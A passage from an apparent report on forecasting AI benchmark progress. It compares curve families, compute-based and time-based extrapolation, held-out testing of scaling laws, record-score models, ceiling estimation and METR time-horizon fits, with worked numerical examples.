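| Linear | 80% | 1.5 | Passes 100% after 2 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 77% | 2.2 | Levels off at 100% |
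| Exponential decay of the error | 73% | 3.4 | Approaches 100% |
| Logistic, ceiling 92% | 75% | 3.6 | Levels off at 92% |
| Power law, clock starts 5 years before first reading | 72% | 5.2 | Approaches 100%, ever more slowly |
| Exponential decay, floor of 8% | 72% | 5.7 | Approaches 92% |
| Power law, clock starts 1 year before first reading | 68% | 19.4 | Approaches 100%, ever more slowly |
| Logistic, ceiling 88% | 74% | Never | Levels off at 88% |

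One more score next year would be enough to rule out exponential growth, and perhaps the straight line. It would help much less in choosing the ceiling of a logistic curve, because the three logistic curves predict scores for next year within three points of one another, which is about the standard error of a score in that range on a 200-item test. Yet two of them reach parity in 2.2 and 3.6 years, and the third never does.

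A power law can also have a floor, which delays parity further. With a floor of 8%, the power law whose clock starts five years before the first reading reaches parity in 11 years instead of 5.2, and the one whose clock starts a year before takes about 103.

### Compute in place of time

Developers improve models largely by using more computation ("compute") for training and by finding better methods. Many forecasters therefore put compute rather than time on the horizontal axis, which changes the names of the curves.

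Suppose the error follows a power law in compute, error = B·C^(−β), and compute grows by a factor G every year, so that C = C₀·G^t. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

error = B·C₀^(−β)·e^(−(β ln G)t)

The error decays exponentially in time, at a yearly rate r = β ln G. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In the example, the error decays at a rate of ln(1.5) = 0.405, so β = 0.405/ln(5) = 0.252, and doubling compute cuts the error by 16%. Reaching parity takes 3.42 more fivefold increases in compute, or 245 times the compute at the second reading.

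The same substitution turns a score that is linear in the logarithm of compute, s = a + b·ln C, into s = (a + b·ln C₀) + (b ln G)t, which is a straight line in time. If five times the compute adds 20 points, the last 30 points take one and a half quintuplings, or 11 times the compute. Likewise, a logistic curve in time corresponds to a logistic curve in log-compute, in which the odds of a right answer follow a power law in compute. On that curve, the last 30 points take 35 times the compute.

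Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, points out that if a model's error approaches its irreducible level exponentially on a logarithmic compute axis, the error above that level follows a power law in compute. The essay extrapolates from benchmark results for eight models of different sizes from the work on GPT-3, without using dates. It estimates how accuracy depends on a model's error in predicting text, uses a scaling law to express that error in terms of compute, and fits both straight lines and logistic curves. Finnveden expected the straight lines to reach scores above 90% too early. Finnveden also thought the logistic curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because they bent soon while the scores so far looked straight. Finnveden fairly calls this speculation, since few scores had yet passed the bend, where the difference between the two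 fits would show.

Economists found the same equivalence decades earlier in the falling cost of manufactured goods. Wright's law is a power law in which unit cost falls by a constant factor with each doubling of cumulative production. The generalised Moore's law says that cost falls exponentially with time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that the two are indistinguishable if production grows at a constant rate, because the yearly rate of decline is then the exponent times the growth rate, which is again r = β ln G. In their data on 51 products and technologies, production grew fairly smoothly, and the two laws forecast about equally well.

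Uneven growth in compute separates its effect on scores from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues show that forecasters can estimate the exponent in Wright's law more precisely when past growth in production has varied more. For AI, even a long run of steady fivefold growth in compute gives very little information about whether compute or the passage of time drives the scores.

### When compute growth slows

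The equivalence holds only while growth is steady, and there are reasons to doubt that fivefold growth can last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of the chips or running longer. But training times have grown about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the point beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense, by around 2027. Developers could respond by building clusters faster.

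The next table assumes that the scores depend only on training compute and that compute growth changes right after the second reading. In the last column, the largest run's compute grows each year by the same amount as in the year before the second reading. If the largest run used 100 units at the second reading, it used 20 units one year earlier, so it gains 80 units each year from then on.

| Relation to compute | Compute needed for 90% | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at a fixed amount a year |
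|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score linear in log-compute | 11 times | 1.5 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Logistic in log-compute, ceiling 100% | 35 times | 2.2 | 3.9 | 43 |
| Error a power law in compute | 245 times | 3.4 | 6.0 | 305 |

Slower exponential growth multiplies every forecast time to parity by the same factor, ln(5)/ln(2.5) = 1.76, without changing the shapes of the curves. The straight line in time has a lower slope, and the exponential decay has a lower rate. The delay in years is longest for the curve that originally gave the latest parity date.

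If compute grows by a fixed amount, the curves change shape as well. The score that was linear in time now rises with the logarithm of time, and the error that decayed exponentially now follows a power law in time. The power law's starting date is not an arbitrary choice, because it is the date when compute would have been zero on its new straight path, 15 months before the second reading. If compute stopped growing altogether, all three scores would stop changing.

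Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply this reasoning to METR's measure. They model time horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, and assume that algorithmic progress comes from the compute developers use for experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates. Under the model, this is possible only if the function is a power law. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

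To test the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that the algorithms stayed the same while compute varied. One common slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The share rose to 95% once they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of model size and training data. The relation levelled off somewhat at the top, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive.

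They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher thresholds are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins, and the same applies to a parity line close to a ceiling.

The assumption about algorithms is the weakest. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms make training about 3.5 times more efficient each year. If that continued regardless of compute, growth in effective compute in the running example would slow only from 17.5 times a year to 8.75, and the power law would reach parity in 4.5 years instead of 3.4. Under their assumption that algorithmic progress slows in step with compute, it reaches parity in 6.0 years. An appendix adds researchers' labour to the model.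 The main result holds if labour slows along with compute, but the delay would be smaller if labour, including labour by AI systems, kept growing. Their model explicitly excludes the possibility that software progress could be self-reinforcing.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anyone plotting those models against training compute alone would see scores rise with little increase in compute, and would wrongly attribute the gains to compute. Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Whitfill and colleagues' view that algorithmic progress itself consumes compute.

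Using calendar time avoids measuring any of this, and for most frontier models there is little choice, because their developers no longer publish training compute. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for that reason, and suggested that the date stands in for both compute and algorithms. It does so only while the mix of the two stays stable. Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

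A sharper break came in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models predict text after pretraining alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity, the measure of error, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the first line in January would have expected a further fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes under eight months.

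In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of compute almost at once. If so, part of the kink comes from the choice of axis, and the points would lie closer to a single curve if plotted against effective compute. The commenter offers this as the default hypothesis. Testing it would require the training compute of the 13 models as well as their dates.

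## Testing curves on results they have not seen

A close fit to past scores is seldom enough to choose a curve, because several families of curves can pass close to all the scores and still give parity dates years apart. A held-out test provides better evidence. The forecaster sets the latest results aside, fits each curve to the earlier ones, and measures how far each curve's predictions are from the results set aside. A survey of scaling laws, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), found that most of the papers it covered did not validate their fits.

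### Why the best fit can predict badly

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained an image model on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images. They then gave it only ten labelled examples of each class in ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, and measured its error rate. They fitted a power law with a floor to the results from up to 500 million training examples, counting repeats, and kept back the results from 1 to 2 billion to test the curve.

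Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted the early results almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted the later results. Halving the excess takes about 18 times as much data with an exponent of −0.24 and under 6 times as much with −0.40.

Such different curves can overlap because a higher error floor can offset a faster decline towards it. In this invented example, curve A has an error rate of 15 + 25x^(−0.40) percent and curve B has 5 + 34.5x^(−0.24) percent, where x is the amount of training data.

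| Training data, x | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| 32 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| 64 | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Data needed for an 18% error rate | 200 | 58 |
| Data needed for a 14% error rate | never | 270 |

Up to x = 16, the curves differ by at most about half a point, which ordinary noise would hide. Choosing the better fit from those results alone is close to guessing, yet the choice determines whether the extrapolation gives a parity date at all. A single held-out result at x = 32 would test the curves where they differ by more than a point.

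Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured the size of this ambiguity in *Ambiguous Fits*. Researchers usually fit scaling laws by searching from a grid of initial guesses and keeping the best result, without knowing whether a better one exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that finds every fit close to the optimum. On synthetic data, they found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss that, when extrapolated far beyond the data, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same model error. That is a difference of 2.7 years if training compute grows fivefold a year.

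On four real sets of training runs, fits at least as good as the one from the usual method disagreed by factors of 14 to 146, or 1.6 to 3.1 years. Part of that spread comes from poor searching, since the usual method's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. The synthetic case is more worrying because better searching would not remove its ambiguity.

### Where to cut and what to score

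The forecaster has to hold out all results beyond a chosen date or scale. If the forecaster removes results at random instead, most of the missing points will lie between known ones, and almost any smooth curve can predict them.

The distance between the cut and the held-out results matters as much. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each curve to the lower half of its range and tested it on the upper half, so their forecasts reached only one doubling ahead, which takes about five months with compute growing fivefold a year. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a longer test, in which a sigmoid fitted a model's accuracy well over its first 80,000 training steps but overshot the true accuracy by 0.11 at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. Ideally, the held-out period is as long as the forecast. For a three-year forecast of a four-year-old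 benchmark, this leaves only one year of scores to fit, so in practice the test is nearly always too short.

Moving the cutoff between fitted and held-out results forward in stages makes better use of a short record. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups. For six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. A logistic curve from release date directly to score had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points on the models that were the best at their release. Using Elo ratings as an intermediate step reduced this to 9.5 points, and using a general score built from the other benchmarks reduced it to 8.2. On a benchmark that gains 20 points a year, these errors equal about five to eight months of progress. The ranking of the three methods is uncertain because each group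 contains only a few record-setting models.

The forecaster also has to decide how to measure forecast error. The table shows four forecasts of an error rate, each wrong by two points.

| Actual error rate | Forecast | Raw miss | Miss in logarithms | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 2 points | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 62% | 2 points | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 0.18 | 0.20 |
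| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Raw error treats all four forecasts alike. Logarithmic error measures the miss relative to the error rate, so it penalizes the last forecast, which was off by a factor of two. Log-odds error penalizes such misses at both ends of the scale. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used logarithmic error because they wanted large and small error rates to count equally.

Raw error is fine when the parity line is in the middle of the range. Near 100%, logarithmic or log-odds error is better, because a curve can have a tiny raw error and still misjudge the number of remaining mistakes by half. If faulty items put a known floor under the benchmark's error rate, the forecaster should score only the error above that floor. It also helps to convert a miss into time by dividing it by the current rate of progress. A two-point miss equals about five weeks on a benchmark gaining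 20 points a year, and a year on one gaining two.

### Extra parameters and the no-change baseline

A curve with more adjustable constants will usually fit past scores better, whether or not it describes anything real. METR kept a two-parameter exponential for this reason in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, since a curve with more parameters would probably overfit data from only 12 models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* likewise acknowledges that its rival S-curve fitted better but had more parameters.

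A held-out test needs no penalty for extra parameters, because constants that only fit noise in the early scores don't help predict later scores and often make the forecast worse. The test works only once. If a forecaster tries five curves on the held-out scores and keeps the winner, those scores have become part of the fitting, and the winner's error will look smaller than it should. The exponent of −0.40 in the vision example has the same problem. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues identified it by looking at the later results, so nobody could have picked it in advance by that method.

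To test curves on unseen results, a forecaster can divide the scores by date into three groups. The forecaster fits every candidate curve to the earliest group, uses the middle group to choose among them, and reports the chosen curve's error on the latest group, which played no part in fitting or choosing it. Few benchmarks have enough scores for this. A less demanding check, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for scaling laws, is to look at the residuals, the gaps between each score and the curve. If the scores fall below the curve, then above it, then below it again, the curve has the wrong shape, even if the gaps are small.

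Two curves can perform about the same even in a good test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared a sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two predicted left-out scores about equally well. They differ mainly near the ends, where the line runs straight into the bound and the sigmoid approaches it gradually.

An error figure means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is to assume that the score will not change. If a benchmark score rose two points in the held-out year, this baseline is off by two points, so a curve that is off by three is less accurate than the baseline, even though a three-point error sounds small. The baseline is harder to beat near a ceiling, where parity lines often are, than when scores are rising quickly.

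### Four scaling curves and 92 tasks

Most large held-out comparisons concern scaling laws, where the horizontal axis is training data or compute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four curves. In the table, ε is the error at scale x, ε∞ is the error floor, ε₀ is the error from random guessing, and c is a negative exponent.

| Curve | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | ε = βx^c | A plain power law |
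| M2 | ε = ε∞ + βx^c | A floor |
| M3 | ε = β(1/x + γ)^(−c) | A floor of βγ^(−c), which the curve approaches differently |
| M4 | (ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c | A floor and a flat start at the guessing level |

They introduced M4 because learning curves often don't start as a power law. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. Its error then drops quickly, and only later settles into a power law. To show the problem, they trained a simple classifier on artificial data with a random 20% of the labels wrong, so the lowest achievable error was exactly 20%. M2 extrapolated correctly only after they discarded the early part of the curve, while M4 did so wherever they set the cutoff.

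The constant α connects two of the curves from the previous section. When α is 0, M4 is the power law with a floor. When α is 1, the left side becomes a ratio like the one in the scaled logit, and M4 is a logistic curve in log-compute that runs between the guessing level and the floor. A forecaster who cannot decide between the two can fit α and let the data lean one way. M4 generally has no neat formula for the error at a given scale, but it does have one for the scale at a given error, which is what a parity forecast needs. If people's error rate is h, then

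x = [(h − ε∞) / (β(ε₀ − h)^α)]^(1/c)

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* describes its test set as 90 tasks, though the tasks it lists add up to 92. It lists 72 in image classification (six models, four datasets, and 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class), five in machine translation, five in language modelling, and ten from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks.

M4 had the lowest held-out error on more than 70% of the image tasks and on four of the five translation tasks. For one translation model, the errors were 0.17 for M1, 0.056 for M2, 0.033 for M3 and 0.013 for M4. These errors are logarithmic, so 0.013 means the forecast was typically off by about 1.3% of the actual value. In language modelling, M2 and M4 nearly tied, as expected if the data already follow a power law with a floor. On BIG-Bench, where the results were noisy, M3 and M4 did equally well.

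M1, the curve without a floor, clearly performed worst. On language modelling, its error was roughly 9 to 25 times that of M2, even for a forecast only one doubling ahead. Leaving out the floor adds far more error than choosing the wrong shape for the curve's approach to it.

Each of these tasks tracks one model design as its training data grows. A series of record scores from rival companies, with new methods every few months, is much messier, and M4's lead may not carry over to it.

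### Broken power laws

M1, M2 and M3 share a limitation, which is that their slope changes only gradually and in one direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the measure of performance, a is its limit, and the product runs over the breaks. With a single break at d₁, the bracket is close to 1 when x is much smaller than d₁, so the excess y − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. When x is much larger than d₁, the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). f₁ sets how abruptly the exponent changes. Unlike M4, which can bend but not reverse, this curve can change direction, so it can describe double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as the model grows.

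This flexibility requires three more constants per break. A curve with one break has six constants, compared with four for M4 and three for M2. Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks before using the real test points. They set aside the last few fitting points and keep the version that predicts them best.

On the same benchmark tasks, the curve had the lowest held-out error on 50 of the 72 image tasks (69.44%) and 15 of the 20 language tasks (75%). M4 came second on the image tasks with ten wins (13.89%), although it had won most of them when compared only with M1 to M3. It won none of the language tasks, where the runners-up won 10% each.

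Counting wins ignores how much worse a curve does when it loses. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, repeated the comparison with average errors and more data. They also tested their own method, a neural network trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with breaks and reversals, and then used to extend real ones. The table gives average logarithmic errors on held-out points.

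| Data | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Broken power law | Lee and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image curves | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 language curves | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 training curves of language models | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

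On the image tasks, the broken power law's lead over M4 nearly disappears, because it often predicts better but does much worse on a few tasks. On the 192 language-model curves, it is the worst of the five formulas, behind even the plain power law. M2's figure for these curves excludes a few failed fits. The broken power law has a large advantage only for double descent, which the other formulas cannot express.

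M4 is therefore the safer default of the five. A series of record scores cannot get worse, so the broken power law's main strength does not help, and there is more noise for its extra constants to fit. The network did best on average in all four groups, but it lost to M4 on the translation and language-modelling curves in the second group. Lee and colleagues suspect that training on complicated shapes made it worse at fitting simple ones, and a forecaster's seven record scores probably follow a simple shape.

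### Breaks that have not happened yet

Caballero and colleagues used their curve to test how far in advance a break can be predicted. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to add four-digit numbers, and varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008. They averaged more than a thousand training runs at each size to reduce random variation. At around 415 examples, the error rate changes from one power law to a much steeper one.

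Their curve could extrapolate the later results only if the fitting data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs. The requirement fell only to about 415 examples, where the break occurs, so even perfect data from before a sharp break contain almost no information about what follows it.

Caballero and colleagues also conclude that nobody currently has a way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Held-out tests cannot help, because a curve can pass them on every result up to today and still fail next month. Forecasters who fitted OpenAI's pretraining results in January 2026 had this problem, because the rate of improvement rose about sevenfold a month later.

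Lee and colleagues also warn that a flat stretch of curve can mean either that a system is approaching its limit or that it has not yet started to improve. The scores look the same in both cases, but the forecasts are opposite. Before concluding that a system is near its limit, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the curve, such as an audit of the answer key.

Scores from before a sharp break may not help a forecast, and may even make it worse. Caballero and colleagues suggest trying several starting points for the data and keeping the one whose fit best predicts the last few scores before the test. In some cases they found only one point after the latest break, so the older points were essential, because a curve can't be fitted to a single point.

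### Record scores on 435 benchmarks

Scaling laws are a simpler problem than benchmark records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tested forecasts of the records directly, starting with data from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish video games as fast as possible. Across 1,731 records in 25 categories, taken from a public website, the improvement from one record to the next shrank as a power law in the record's number.

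They then applied the idea to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, which they collected in November 2021. All the measures were bounded between 0% and 100%, so they expressed each as an error rate and measured improvements in log-odds. If Lₜ is the log-odds of the error at the t-th record, their model is

ln(Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁) = α + β·ln t + noise

This makes the typical improvement e^α·t^β. Most benchmarks have too few records to estimate both constants, so Erdil and Sevilla assumed that each benchmark's α comes from a common bell curve and estimated that curve from all the benchmarks together. In the version they report, every benchmark has the same β, estimated at −0.573, and the average α is −1.545. The first improvement is then typically 0.21 in log-odds, which would lower a 20% error rate to 16.8%. The tenth is typically 0.057, which would lower a 20% error rate to 19.1%.

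The held-out test covered the 254 benchmarks with at least four records. It compared three ways of predicting the hidden last improvement on each: the power law, a version in which improvements shrink exponentially, and a forecast of no improvement. L1 error averages the absolute sizes of the misses, and L2 error gives large misses more weight.

| Forecast | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
|---|---|---|
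| No change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Improvements shrink exponentially | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Improvements shrink as a power law | 16.93% | 10.61% |

Both models had about 30% less L2 error than the no-change forecast, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Erdil and Sevilla do not claim that the power law beats the exponential, because the gap between them is small and the comparison is noisy.

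The model predicts the size of the next record but not when it will happen. Forecasting a parity date also requires predicting how often records are broken. Erdil and Sevilla built a timing model only for speedruns, where the two models together beat the no-change forecast eight weeks ahead.

The model also includes enough noise that the top of its 95% interval for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Improvements ten times larger than the recent norm should come about once in fifty records. Any smooth curve through record scores hides such jumps.

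Erdil and Sevilla considered a simpler explanation of records, in which each attempt is a random draw and a record is the best draw so far. A record in the top 10% of draws takes about ten more attempts to beat, and the next one takes about twenty. At a constant rate of attempts, the wait between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The actual waits were constant or grew slowly, so either the rate of attempts rose rapidly or the attempts got better.

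### Were the benchmarks far from saturation?

The exponent β also determines whether the error rate approaches zero or a positive floor. The remaining improvement in log-odds is the sum of all future terms t^β. This sum is finite if β is below −1, so the error rate levels off above zero. If β is −1 or above, the sum grows without limit and the error rate approaches zero.

With β = −1.5, the terms never add up to more than 2.61, however many records there are, and the first hundred records account for 2.41 of that. If the first improvement is 0.21, a benchmark that starts at an error rate of 40% would never get below about 28%. With β = −0.5, the first hundred terms add up to 19 and the first ten thousand to 199. The sum keeps growing, so the error rate has no floor above zero.

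For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla found exponents close to −1, which left the question open. For machine learning they found about −0.5. They inferred that the benchmarks were generally far from their best possible values, and that the data showed no sign of a slowdown from approaching them. They still suspected that most benchmarks have a positive floor, and so expected the trend to change at some point.

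Later results support the inference as a description of 2021, since scores on many benchmarks of that period kept rising for years. But it was soon outdated as a forecast. Akhtar and colleagues found a high saturation index in just over half of the language benchmarks that date from roughly 2020 or before. Erdil and Sevilla's collection was broader, covering many kinds of machine learning, and a high saturation index means only that the top systems are too close to separate. Still, "no sign of a slowdown" in 2021 was compatible with about half of a comparable set running out of room for improvement within roughly four years.

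The test was unlikely to give warning that a benchmark was nearing its floor. Any benchmark will show an exponent above −1 while its records are well above the floor, whether the floor is at 1% or 10%. Because all the benchmarks shared one exponent, a few that were close to their limits could not stand out from the hundreds that were not. A benchmark that has reached its floor also stops producing records, so it drops out of the data just when it would be informative.

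A more basic weakness is that the evidence from 254 held-out records was too weak to distinguish a model that implies a floor from one that doesn't. If improvements shrink exponentially, they add up to a finite total, so the exponential version of the model implies a positive floor on every benchmark. The power law that Erdil and Sevilla fitted implies no floor. The held-out errors were 17.3% for the exponential version and 16.93% for the power law, a difference they considered too noisy to interpret.

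## Inferring a ceiling from the data so far

Without an audit of the answer key, a forecaster can still estimate the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the scores. The estimate is more reliable when the scores cover more of the S-curve. Below the inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling, a logistic curve is so close to exponential growth that very different ceilings fit about equally well. The estimate remains imprecise for some time after the scores pass the inflection point.

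### Three ceilings for one set of scores

Suppose the best system on a test scores 3.5%, 6.7%, 12% and 20% in four successive years. The table shows three logistic curves fitted to those scores, each with a different ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Worst miss on past scores | Score next year | Score in three years | Years to 35% | Years to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 points | 27% | 36% | 2.5 | Never |
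| 60% | under 0.1 points | 30% | 48% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0.2 points | 32% | 63% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The curves miss the data by far less than the standard error of a 20% score on a 200-item test, which is nearly 3 points. But the inflection point is now on the first curve and more than two years away on the third. Another year of data would not show which curve is right, because their predictions for next year span only five points.

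A logistic curve's percentage growth rate at a score s is r(1 − s/K), where r is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. Plotted against the score, this rate is a straight line that starts at r and reaches zero at K, so estimating the ceiling means extending the line to zero. If the true ceiling is 60% and the best score so far is 20%, the data cover only the first third of the line.

Three equally spaced scores are enough to fix a logistic curve exactly, and its ceiling is

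K = [s₂²(s₁ + s₃) − 2s₁s₂s₃] / (s₂² − s₁s₃)

The denominator is zero when the scores grow by a constant factor, as in exponential growth. Early in an S-curve it is a small difference between two similar numbers (144 and 134 for the last three scores above), so a small error in one score greatly changes the calculated ceiling. The next table shows the ceiling a forecaster would calculate with a one-point error in the latest score, at different points along a curve whose true ceiling is 60%.

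| Latest three scores | Ceiling if the last is 1 point too low | Ceiling if the last is 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, 6.7%, 12% | 23% | None |
| 6.7%, 12%, 20% | 38% | 156% |
| 12%, 20%, 30% | 48% | 83% |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 53% | 71% |
| 30%, 40%, 48% | 55% | 68% |
| 40%, 48%, 53% | 56% | 67% |

When the score is at the inflection point, 30%, a one-point error still leaves a 35-point range of possible ceilings. The range narrows to about 13 points once the score reaches four-fifths of the ceiling. More scores would average out some of the noise, but the error on most benchmarks is larger than one point.

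Progress in real scores is also uneven. If developers have a slow year, the growth rate drops, and the fitted ceiling moves closer to the current scores.

### Leaderboards that seemed to be levelling off

In 2025, a forecaster on an online forum fitted S-curves to the record scores on four AI leaderboards, hoping to find evidence of irreducible error in the leaderboards. Some curves were logistic and others were scaled Gaussian cumulative curves. All of them levelled off below 80%, implying that more than 20% of the items were beyond any system. The forecaster didn't believe this and concluded that slowing progress had lowered the estimated ceilings.

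One benchmark in that discussion was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. *tdko's Shortform* gives its record in August 2025 as about 75% and notes that the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, had called for 85% by the end of that month. The record reached about 81% in December. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page that collects published results, now lists Claude Fable 5 first, at 95%.

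The ceiling below 80% was therefore at least 15 points too low. The slowdown also ended. The record's log-odds rose by 0.35 in the four months to December and by about 1.5 in roughly the next six. Some of that gain may come from memorisation, because leaked tasks were one reason OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. But memorised answers count towards the score, which is what the curves were supposed to predict.

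An audit would have given a better ceiling here. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the items are faulty, so the attainable limit is about 90–95%, and the current record is at the top of that range.

Audits can also mislead by setting the ceiling too low. On SWE-Bench Pro, the proposed replacement, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. OpenAI's automated review then found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and its human reviewers found 34.1%. If no model could pass a broken task, the ceiling would be 73% or 66%, both below the 80.3% already reached. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones by the automated count, or 42% by the human count. This is possible because many of the faults are tests that require implementation details missing from the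 instructions, which a model can supply by luck or from memory.

The forum analyst also proposed a way to detect a slowdown without estimating a ceiling. Task lengths on SWE-bench Verified look roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the length of task that AI can handle grows exponentially, the benchmark score should follow a Gaussian S-curve, whose upper half mirrors its lower half. A system that goes from 16% to 50% in one year should then go from 50% to 84% in the next. If it takes much longer, progress has slowed or the benchmark has many faulty items. The analyst expected the signal from any one benchmark to be weak and suggested combining several. The method requires scores on both sides of the middle, so it doesn't work for a benchmark still in its early years.

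### An S-curve through METR's time horizons

Time horizons have no ceiling to estimate, at least by definition. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. METR therefore argued in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the long-run trend must eventually be faster than exponential if such a system is ever built. For 2019 to 2025, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which implied a doubling about every seven months (R² = 0.98). METR also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

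Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania repeated that S-curve fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and got the opposite result. Using the 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, they estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential.

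The gap between those errors means less than it seems to, because Ge and colleagues measured error on the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its logarithm. The units must be minutes, so typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. On that scale the early models hardly count. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and a curve that puts it at 8 adds only 16 to the total squared error, while a curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 15% adds over 400. If error is measured in logarithms, the first miss adds about 25 times as much as the second. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses the logarithm, because progress is then roughly linear. The S-curve also had an extra constant, and nobody tested either curve on later results. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that the comparison is not fair.

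The S-curve mostly reflects the last few models, whose horizons had been rising in a fairly straight line since late 2024. Those horizons were uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so one or two extra successes could move a model's horizon significantly.

The fit also implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at the inflection point. The record horizons on either side of June 2025 were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4. If the curve passed close to those points, its ceiling was between three and four hours.

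The next record exceeded that level. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, and that result was already public when Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 followed that month at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR.

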